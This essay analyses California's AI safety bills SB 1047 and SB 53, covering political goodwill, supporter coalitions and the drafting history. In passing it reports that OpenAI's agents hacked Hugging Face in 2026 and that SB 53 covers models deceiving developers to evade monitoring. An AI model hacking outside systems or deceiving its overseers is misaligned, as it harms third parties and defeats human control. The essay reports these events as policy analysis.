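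Mission Local approached the signatories in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. Lofgren and Khanna stood by their opposition, while most of the others declined to comment or did not respond. Khanna said that federal regulation was better, and that he had been calling for an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. He blamed this method for the hack. Khanna therefore opposed SB 1047 but not safety rules in general, since such an institute could intervene in how companies train their models, which SB 53 does not allow California to do.

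It is hard to read much into the others' silence. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then, and an office may have little to gain from answering questions about an old letter. But members who have called a risk "hypothetical" in writing will find it awkward to say later that it was real. If SB 1047 had never existed, they could have responded to the hack without explaining that letter. The fight may have done lasting harm in this way, although nothing suggests that the eight would otherwise have championed AI safety.

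### Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic stayed on good terms with advocates. It gave SB 1047 qualified support in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 the next year. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and third-party monitoring, a more interventionist position than the company had taken in 2024. But Anthropic was the large developer most sympathetic to the bill's aims, so its good relations with advocates are little evidence of how much goodwill the fight used up.

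OpenAI became more hostile before it became friendlier. In the year before September 2025 it hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites. It also subpoenaed Encode AI, then a three-person organisation. Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before publicly accusing OpenAI of intimidation, because he did not want the dispute to distract from the bill. OpenAI had already fought the sponsors over SB 1047 and was now fighting them over a much weaker proposal, which fits the "used up" hypothesis well.

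After its own agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California on August 21, 2026, to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web. On September 9, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of those bills in the past and said it had reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities".

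He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, though The Next Web points out that the company backed it only after Newsom had signed it. Calvin, remembering OpenAI's behaviour at the time, called the claim "a little funny", but he welcomed the new request because many policymakers still didn't realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for changing its position. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that stricter rules would cost smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the rules might be needed anyway. OpenAI made the same point about costs when it lobbied against state rules in 2025. Whatever the company's motives, its change of position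 shows that the hostility of 2024 and 2025 was not permanent.

Meta and Google show less sign of movement. Meta stood out in 2025 as the major developer that had not signed the European code, and it set up its own super PAC in California. A Google DeepMind employee was among 1,134 people in the industry who asked Washington in July 2026 for a way to slow the AI race, but an employee's signature doesn't commit the company.

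Employees and executives have sometimes reacted very differently to Wiener. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to SB 1047, quoted a 2024 article asking why he would alienate the technology community, arguably the most important interest group for someone hoping to represent San Francisco in Congress. When he ran two years later, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support him, according to Mission Local.

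### Academics and open-source developers

From the New World also argues that academics and companies had little reason to lobby on AI until SB 1047 gave them one, so legislators had heard mainly from safety groups. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, said it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill, and wanted a narrower one about near-term harms. The newsletter claims that lawmakers then changed their minds once they caught up on the evidence, but that is hard to reconcile with the large majorities for the bill in both houses. Its claim that the bill drew in new groups is plausible. Many researchers had probably never thought about the safety movement's legislative plans, and SB 1047 made some of them opponents.

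Some of that opposition was to particular provisions. Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that the bill would hurt open-source research, joined the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. The group's report revived most of the vetoed policies but, as Transformer noted, did not seriously discuss legal liability. An academic could evidently dislike SB 1047 and still support transparency rules.

Dean Ball also remained friendly, though he thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the safety movement a "long-term friend" of people who want technology to improve the world. But some of its members were talking about joining forces with unions and campaigners against disinformation to push a much broader bill, and Ball worried that this would turn AI safety into a generic anti-technology cause. A year later he doubted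 that SB 53 would reassure the public, but told Transformer "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

Newsom had no trouble finding academics to advise him on his 2026 order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford. None of the three led the academic opposition to SB 1047, as Li and Andrew Ng did, so their appointments don't show that any critic had changed position.

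Open-source developers still have their main objection, which is to being held responsible for what strangers do with a model after release. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the bill in 2024. In August 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, over two weeks before OpenAI made its own request. Hugging Face hosts many open models, but it was also the victim of the hack, and open-source developers can accept disclosure much more easily than responsibility for other people's use of their models. Even while calling for mandatory rules, Lehane warned against letting safety policy become "open-weights policy by another name".

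### Republicans in Washington

Leicht's prediction looks most accurate here. Some Republican senators once supported the advocates. By March 2026 the White House was proposing to override nearly all state AI laws, and in September President Trump called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

SB 1047 is a weak explanation for this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, opposed the bill, as From the New World noted, but so did Pelosi and eight other House Democrats. The Republicans also won the presidency five weeks after the veto, and Lost Coast Outpost attributes Trump's enthusiasm for faster development to competition with China. Trump would have had that reason without Wiener's bill. The fight did help make Ball a prominent critic, and he later advised the White House on AI, but his view of SB 53 was much milder than the administration's view of state laws.

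### Whether there was much goodwill to lose

One could object that goodwill that ended at the first real request was never worth much. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that the AI industry largely does not want to be regulated, and especially does not want to be liable for harm. On that view, companies were friendly before 2024 because nobody had asked them for anything. OpenAI's resistance to SB 53 in 2025 supports this, since that bill had no new liability for catastrophes and mostly required large developers to publish documents that many of them already published. If OpenAI resisted even that, it is hard to imagine a binding bill that it would have welcomed in 2024. But OpenAI might have been easier to deal with in 2025 if it had not just been through SB 1047.

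Leicht anticipated this objection, writing that the common-sense pitch may have been an illusion but was useful because politicians who expected no fight were more willing to start work on a bill. Even untested goodwill can get advocates a meeting or a public statement that some regulation is needed.

I think the objection is mostly right about companies. Any binding rule would have tested their goodwill, so SB 1047 probably made that test come sooner. Waiting might have helped, since OpenAI itself was asking for stricter rules by the summer of 2026, but nobody could have planned on that in early 2024.

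The reply is stronger when applied to politicians. A legislator who supports a safety bill only because it seems uncontroversial has a vote that counts as much as any other, and a public fight can scare that legislator away. This probably began before the veto, since no votes in the Senate increased over the summer of 2024 and some Assembly members avoided voting on the bill.

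## Whether the fight built a coalition

While some legislators were backing away from SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, the bill was gaining supporters outside the Capitol. In a statement on the veto, Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill had "inspired a national movement". Losing campaigns often make such claims, but California's legislature publishes lists of the organisations that support each bill, so we can check how many of SB 1047's supporters signed up again when Wiener introduced SB 53.

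### Three sponsors with different aims

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which employed Calvin in 2024, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit run by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 the centre organised a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders. According to Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the centre set up the lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for more direct help. Ball opposed the bill and claimed that the centre had drafted it "in all but name". Even if that is an exaggeration, the group supplied much of the technical knowledge for the bill.

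It also gave opponents something to attack. While the bill was being written, Hendrycks co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to the companies it covered. After the news site Pirate Wires reported on the start-up, he announced that he would give up his stake. The centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Open Philanthropy had also given $500,000 to California YIMBY, a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, and Ball took this as a sign that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years. The grant is weak evidence of that, since a politician can want more housing without adopting his allies' views on AI, but it suggests that some of the relationships behind SB 1047 were older than the bill.

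Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, brought young people into the coalition. Teenagers founded it, and by 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people. It had earlier worked on present harms such as algorithmic discrimination and threats to privacy. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, rejected the idea that campaigners had to choose between these harms and longer-term risks, because campaigners on both were up against the same companies. In its letter to the legislature, Encode asked for testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on dangerous abilities and continued monitoring. It also pointed out that no publicly known model was yet large enough for the bill to cover.

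Economic Security California Action was mainly worried about concentrated economic power. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a Senate committee's analysis from that April, in which the group complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that everyone else needed. To remedy this, the April version of the bill included CalCompute and rules that made cloud providers and frontier developers publish their prices and stopped them from favouring some customers over others. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) quoted its director, Teri Olle, as saying that large technology companies had "put profits over the public interest" for decades. Hendrycks called the same vote a landmark for AI safety.

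The sponsors could back the bill for different reasons. Calvin told KQED that people could support it without finding the "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, since hackers could use AI to take down critical infrastructure. This made it easier to recruit supporters, but it also meant that many of them had never accepted the argument that led the Center for AI Safety to want a bill.

### Supporters who joined later

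Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, endorsed the bill in early August 2024, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Opponents had been citing Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, so the endorsements made it harder to claim that experts rejected the bill. Bengio published an op-ed on the day of the Assembly vote. Hinton said he wanted "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office included in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

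The August amendments won over others. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called it very reasonable, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes had further addressed his main concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic also became more supportive. The company's letter to Newsom was cautious, though, and did not promise any campaigning.

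Elon Musk's support was useful to the sponsors because opponents portrayed the bill as the work of overbearing Democrats, and he was clearly not one. The bill would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, including his own AI company, xAI, which weakens the suspicion some people had that he wanted to burden his Californian competitors. Hendrycks was already advising xAI on safety, so Musk's support may have owed more to that relationship than to the campaign.

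SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom was mostly about actors' own concerns, such as AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. A later open letter from people in the entertainment industry dealt more with catastrophic risk. According to Hyperdimensional, Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, including some who dismissed that risk. Celebrities attract attention that a think tank can't, and the union has influence in California politics. But signing a letter doesn't commit an actor to doing anything more.

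Employees of technology companies seem to have been more supportive of the bill than their employers were. Wiener's office said that polls had found tech workers even more likely than the general public to support it. Anthropic and OpenAI staff later gave money to Wiener's congressional campaign. This is better evidence than a poll because donors have to give something up, although they may have liked him for other reasons.

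### What the polls could show

Opponents published the first poll. Alexander parodied its question as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. Supporters then worked with critics on a question both sides considered fair, and 62% of respondents favoured the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was strong among Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and tech workers.

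Those figures leave only 13% without an opinion, though most Californians had probably never heard of the bill. Many respondents must have formed their opinion while listening to the question. Agreeing on neutral wording prevents either side from tilting the result, but it can't give people a considered view. A few weeks of advertising about lost jobs, or one serious AI accident, might have changed the numbers a lot.

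The poll still showed that most Californians liked the idea of safety rules for the largest AI models when they heard a fair description of them, and that neither party's voters were hostile. A sponsor could use that to reassure a nervous legislator. But the poll didn't measure how much respondents cared. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator cared enough to have registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune.

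### Whether to ally with unions and the left

Soon after the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much larger bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with measures for unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Other supporters said that moderates friendly to Silicon Valley had designed SB 1047, and warned that the industry would get a much worse offer next time from people who disliked technology.

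Ball thought that such an alliance would produce "use-based" regulation, with separate rules for each way people use AI. In Hyperdimensional, he argued that officials define "high-stakes" uses so broadly that the term covers most valuable activity, and noted that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. He thought safety advocates were mostly optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and would lose that character in an "unholy alliance" with unions and others. He preferred to split SB 1047 into parts, but admitted that the broad alliance might work and was probably the easier path.

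Alexander, who thought supporters had already conceded enough, answered with a socialist slogan, "That already was the compromise". He added that allies don't have to share a philosophy, since the United States fought alongside socialists in the Second World War and remained capitalist. He suggested finding out what Ball's side and the left would each offer, then taking the better deal.

Alexander also believed that the fight had removed an obstacle to working with the left. Socialists had accused safety advocates of serving the technology companies by exaggerating how powerful AI was. Once advocates fought those companies over a bill, the accusation was harder to believe. Alexander's evidence, sympathetic coverage in the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, is weak. He acknowledged that the *Jacobin* writer, Garrison Lovely, was already an effective altruist. Nathan Robinson,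 the editor of *Current Affairs*, said he had changed his mind about AI because he had used it and found it powerful, which would have happened without SB 1047.

Both writers linked the choice of allies to the bill's scope. Ball expected more allies to mean a broader bill, and Alexander saw little point in offering a narrower one. In 2025 the sponsors had more allies, including more of organised labour, but backed a much narrower bill.

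### Who came back for SB 53

This comparison of the two bills' supporters uses four official lists. For SB 1047, CalMatters reproduces one from April 2024, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contains another from June 18. For SB 53, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified one on September 9, and the other is from September 11, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The 2024 lists contain 44 supporters and the 2025 lists contain 60, with renamed and affiliated groups counted once. Thirteen organisations supported both bills. The table names them and gives examples of the others.

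| Kind of organisation | Both bills | Only on the SB 1047 lists | Only on the SB 53 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Encode, Economic Security California Action | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Secure AI Project |
| AI safety and research groups | Apart Research, Future of Life Institute, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Safe AI Future | FAR AI, Gladstone AI, The Future Society | AI Futures Project, Center for Human-Compatible AI, The Midas Project |
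| Unions | SEIU California, District Council of Iron Workers | None | California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Companies and investors | Depict.ai, Elicit, Momentum | AE Studio, Imbue, Mythos Ventures | Anthropic, Scorecard |
| Political, community and children's groups | Indivisible | Latino Community Foundation | California Democratic Party, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
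| Universities and public bodies | None | Chapman University | University of California, Little Hoover Commission |

About 70% of the names on the 2024 lists were missing in 2025, many of them start-ups, investment firms and student groups. The June 2024 analysis quotes a joint letter from a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities", and some of these supporters may only have signed that letter.

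A missing name doesn't always mean a group lost interest. The Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute were on the April 2024 list, absent in June and back in 2025. The two SB 53 lists are two days apart, yet eighteen organisations appear on just one of them. Names that first appear in 2025 may not be new supporters either, because the 2024 lists leave out anyone who joined in the last three months of the campaign. SAG-AFTRA and Musk were among those late supporters, and neither is on the SB 53 lists. But Economic Security California Action counted celebrities among SB 53's backers, so some of the actors may have returned as individuals.

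The coalition's biggest loss was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. By April 2025, Secure AI Project had replaced it alongside the other two sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But Calvin had moved to Encode and worked on SB 53 from there, so some of the fund's experience stayed in the coalition.

In 2024, Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, both said they would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Oakland Privacy fully supported SB 53, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation is not on that bill's list of supporters or its list of opponents.

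Adding its name to a list takes an organisation little effort, so the thirteen are not equally good evidence of a lasting coalition. The two returning sponsors are the strongest evidence, because they put staff into both campaigns and Encode kept going after OpenAI subpoenaed it. The two unions and Indivisible, a progressive campaigning network, matter because none of them exists to work on AI, and they could easily have dropped the subject after a defeat. The safety groups are weaker evidence, because they would probably have supported any serious bill on catastrophic risk. A small core and some outside allies therefore lasted, while the much larger group around them changed from one bill to the next.

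The newcomers' support is harder to credit to SB 1047. Some had separate reasons to like SB 53, which directs the state to try to place CalCompute within the University of California and reserves three of the fourteen seats on CalCompute's planning consortium for labour organisations. Newsom's expert group had also made the policy more respectable, and the sponsors' letter of support relied heavily on the group's report. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The company told legislators it had considered the lessons of SB 1047, so the earlier fight did matter in its case, though partly as an example of what to avoid.

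### What partners wanted in return

Ball's fear that unions and other critics of AI would take over the agenda did not come true in SB 53. The law has no rules about jobs, actors' voices or disinformation. Economic Security California Action kept CalCompute but not the pricing rules from the April 2024 version of SB 1047. The state expected that planning CalCompute would cost about $2.5 million, and that the University of California might have to pay much more if it ever hosts the cluster.

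The partners affected how the sponsors presented the bill. A joint letter of August 7, 2025 (Encode AI, 2025) described CalCompute before any safety requirement. This order probably suited legislators with no interest in catastrophic risk, but it also gave them less reason to learn why the safety groups wanted the law. That could matter when the groups ask for a stronger one.

Partners may also expect help with their own bills. Suppose a union that has supported two frontier AI bills asks the safety groups to back limits on replacing workers with AI. The groups would make new opponents if they agreed, including companies that never train a large model, but the union would have less reason to help again if they refused. The California Democratic Party's support carries a similar risk, because an endorsement that helps in Sacramento could put off Republicans in Washington.

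Anthropic's influence, by contrast, favored lighter requirements. The company joined the official list of supporters only after Wiener had narrowed SB 53 on September 5, and its letter praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Hinton had supported SB 1047 because he wanted a law with teeth. Advocates who wanted to restore SB 1047's tougher requirements in 2025 could have cited his argument, but they would have risked losing the only large AI company that had joined them.

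## How the vetoed bill became SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to work out what California should do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because Li helped lead the group, the industry could hardly dismiss its advice as alarmist.

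The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. Reviewers of the draft ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

### What the experts recommended

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they did respond to Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. They argued that evidence includes simulations, stress tests and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. Members of Congress had criticized SB 1047 for focusing on hypothetical risks, but the governor's own experts thought a government could reasonably act on some risks before anyone had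 been hurt.

One of their examples was the Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and compromised 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had already identified the weaknesses, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents instead of the design, and the flaws were entrenched by the time the internet became a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues also discussed tobacco and oil companies, which had good internal research on the harm their products did but told the public that the science was uncertain. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", which meant using what the companies know and having somebody else check it.

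The experts' advice on transparency started from how little companies disclosed. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release. The experts wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release tests. Because a company can only disclose what it knows, they also wanted outsiders to assess the models, with legal protection for researchers whom companies might otherwise ban from their services.

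They noted that existing law mostly protects whistleblowers who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be breaking no law, so they suggested considering protection for good-faith reports of danger too. They also proposed requiring developers to report accidents and letting users report them voluntarily. They accepted compute thresholds as imperfect but useful, provided that the state could change the number or replace compute with another measure. They were warier of thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

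SB 1047 had contained a version of nearly everything the report recommended, including outside checks and protection for whistleblowers whose employers had broken no law. But none of the report's eight principles called for a ban on unreasonably risky releases, a duty to be able to shut models down, or new powers for the state to sue over harm. A bill that followed the report closely would therefore keep SB 1047's disclosure requirements and audits.

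### From January to July

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, without waiting for the report, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The version that went through the Senate that spring had two main parts, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both from SB 1047. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said at a hearing that September that CalCompute had "nearly universal support" in both years, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). No senator voted against SB 53 in committee or on the floor that spring.

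Getting the modest bill through the Senate also let Wiener rewrite it in the Assembly once the experts reported, without starting again with a new bill. He announced his rewrite on July 9, three weeks after the final report. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented these duties as the advice of the governor's experts, and as a way to make voluntary promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding. The timing was good because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a federal bill.

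A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by requiring yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Committee staff noted that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to have that ability. To spare start-ups, the committee added a floor of $100 million in annual revenue. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee acted despite renewed industry objections. The audits were still in the bill when it reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August.

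### The September amendments

On September 5, a week before the final votes, Wiener cut the bill back. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president for public policy, told the committee on September 11 that the changes came from negotiations "both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders", according to the CalMatters transcript. Newsom's office therefore negotiated before the bill passed, which it apparently had not done in 2024. Billen did not say who had asked for which change.

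The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes. The amended bill dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue floor to $500 million. Contractors, including outside testers, lost their whistleblower protection. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered, and the Department of Technology would instead make recommendations to the legislature. The theft of a model's weights now counted as a critical safety incident only if somebody was hurt or killed. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models used only internally, but had to send the state confidential summaries.

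But a few changes made the bill stricter. Wiener lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and he gave frontier developers below the revenue cutoff their own basic disclosure duties.

Removing the audits moved the bill away from the report it was supposed to carry out, since the experts had put so much weight on independent checks. The bill's preamble departs from the report in the same way. Several of the legislative findings in SB 53's final text copy the experts' principles almost word for word, with small cuts. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments of transparency, but the law's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. The law also drops the phrase "trust-but-verify approach" from another principle on transparency that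 it copies.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in this reduced form. In its letter, the company argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on their voluntary safety disclosures, and that SB 53 would hold them all to the same standard. The argument had merit, and it also served Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company was already bearing most of the cost of compliance. No other large developer spoke at the September hearing. When Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked why the big platforms had taken no position, Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them.

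### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. A year earlier, the Assembly had passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Assembly had more than halved, and Dixon was among those voting yes. But in the Senate, SB 53 got one vote fewer than SB 1047, even though it was a far weaker bill. At least five of the eight senators who opposed it must have voted for the modest version in May, because only three members did not vote then.

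Both bills passed comfortably, so the main thing to explain is why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. His announcement said the law built on a report he had called for, which was based on "an empirical, science-based analysis". He had found such analysis missing from SB 1047. Wiener thanked him for convening the experts and for "working with us to refine the legislation". Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law moved the state towards their principles, and nobody in the announcement mentioned SB 1047.

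### The two bills compared

The table compares SB 1047's enrolled text with SB 53 as signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same compute threshold; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Kept, with a different money test |
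| Updating the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a department's advice | Weakened |
| Safety documents | Detailed protocol, in place before training and published with redactions | Published framework describing the company's own approach, which it must follow | Weakened |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required at release | New |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
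| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Incident reports from the public | No provision | The state must accept them | New |
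| Risk from internal use | Safety duties applied, but no regular reports | Confidential summaries to the state, by default every three months | New |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Weakened |
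| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Weakened |
| Cloud providers | Had to identify customers training large models | No duties | Dropped |
| State oversight board | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Consortium to plan a public computing cluster | Same | Kept |
| Local rules | No provision | Cities and counties may not regulate frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk | New |

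The bills differ most in what a company can be sued for. Under SB 1047, a company could have followed its own protocol fully and still broken the law. SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions and then do what they described. Suppose a company's framework sets a very lax test for whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the company releases a model that barely passes. The attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that the release was unreasonably risky, but under SB 53 the company is not liable on that point if it described its test honestly and followed it.

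SB 53's penalties are weaker overall than SB 1047's, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. But the state can collect them without showing any harm or danger, which it could not have done under SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments. In response, business groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

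SB 53 also improves on the older bill in places. It counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a company can't stay below the line by splitting its training into stages. It also explicitly names incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which SB 1047 covered only in general terms. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* called this requirement a world first.

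Most of the provisions Wiener dropped were the ones opponents had attacked hardest. SB 53 omits the shutdown duty, the obligations before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline and the large penalties, all of which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

### How the first fight helped

The best-documented benefit of SB 1047 is text that SB 53's drafters could reuse. The CalCompute sections of the two bills are nearly identical. SB 53's first two findings, on California's lead in AI and the technology's promise for medicine and wildfire prevention, are close copies of SB 1047's. Both bills define a safety document as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling risk, give companies 30 days to publish a material change to it, and require monthly updates to employees who raise concerns anonymously. Committee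 staff wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047", along with the European Union's AI Act and the expert report. Reusing this text probably helped Wiener publish a full regulatory scheme three weeks after the experts finished, though a capable drafter could have written most of these clauses without the failed campaign for SB 1047.

There is good but indirect evidence that Wiener and his staff also benefited from knowing the objections. The revenue floor, the redactions and the absence of a shutdown duty all address complaints from 2024. At the September hearing, Dixon began with "Deja vu all over again" and asked how members could know that the bill wouldn't stifle innovation. Wiener told her he had been making his case on that point since the start of the previous year's effort. When Joe Patterson, another member, raised the problem of developers outside California, Wiener had a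 ready answer, which was that the law applies to anyone doing business in the state.

Opponents also had experience from the SB 1047 fight, but it did not always help them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacked SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. SB 1047 had contained such a threshold, but the amended SB 53 did not.

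A third possibility is that the report by Newsom's own experts made SB 53 hard to veto. This explanation has some merit. The sponsors' letter of support matched the bill's main duties to four of the report's recommendations, and Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, would have had trouble rejecting SB 53 after his chosen experts had supplied one. But the report constrained him only loosely, since he could sign a law without outside audits and still present it as faithful to the report. On the other side, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also quoted the report, using its warning about company-size thresholds to argue against SB 53's revenue floor and for a focus on the model's risk instead. Both sides were now citing a document that treated catastrophic risk as a proper subject for state policy, which probably helped Wiener more than any single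 recommendation.

Finally, SB 53 may have looked moderate because SB 1047 had been tougher. Committee staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", Wiener used much the same words at the hearing, and Anthropic explained its support partly by contrasting the two bills. But no document shows a legislator or an official choosing SB 53 because SB 1047 had been worse. If the contrast moved legislators, it should have moved senators as well as Assembly members, and the final Senate vote gives no sign of that.

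### Other explanations for SB 53

AI models improved a great deal between the veto and the signature. Bommasani and colleagues noted in their report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since their March draft, and Wiener quoted that passage when he announced his July amendments. Better models may well explain why the subject stayed on the agenda, but they don't explain the bill's contents well, because Wiener removed the audits and cut the penalties while the evidence of danger was growing.

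Another explanation is that companies were already doing most of what SB 53 required. According to the law's findings, the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. Anthropic wrote in its letter that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had approaches like its own. This made SB 53 easy to defend, because a company that objected would have had to explain why it minded being held to its own policy. However, developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, three months before the final votes on SB 1047, so supporters could have made the same argument for the disclosure parts of that bill. The argument could not have helped them defend its liability provisions or its ban on risky releases, which went well beyond anything the companies had promised.

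The last rival explanation, and the strongest, is that SB 53's demands cost companies less. SB 53 required documents and a modest amount of reporting, with small fines, so a governor worried about driving AI companies away had much less to fear from it than from SB 1047. The version that came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration in the summer of 2025 was cheaper for companies in almost every respect, and he signed it.

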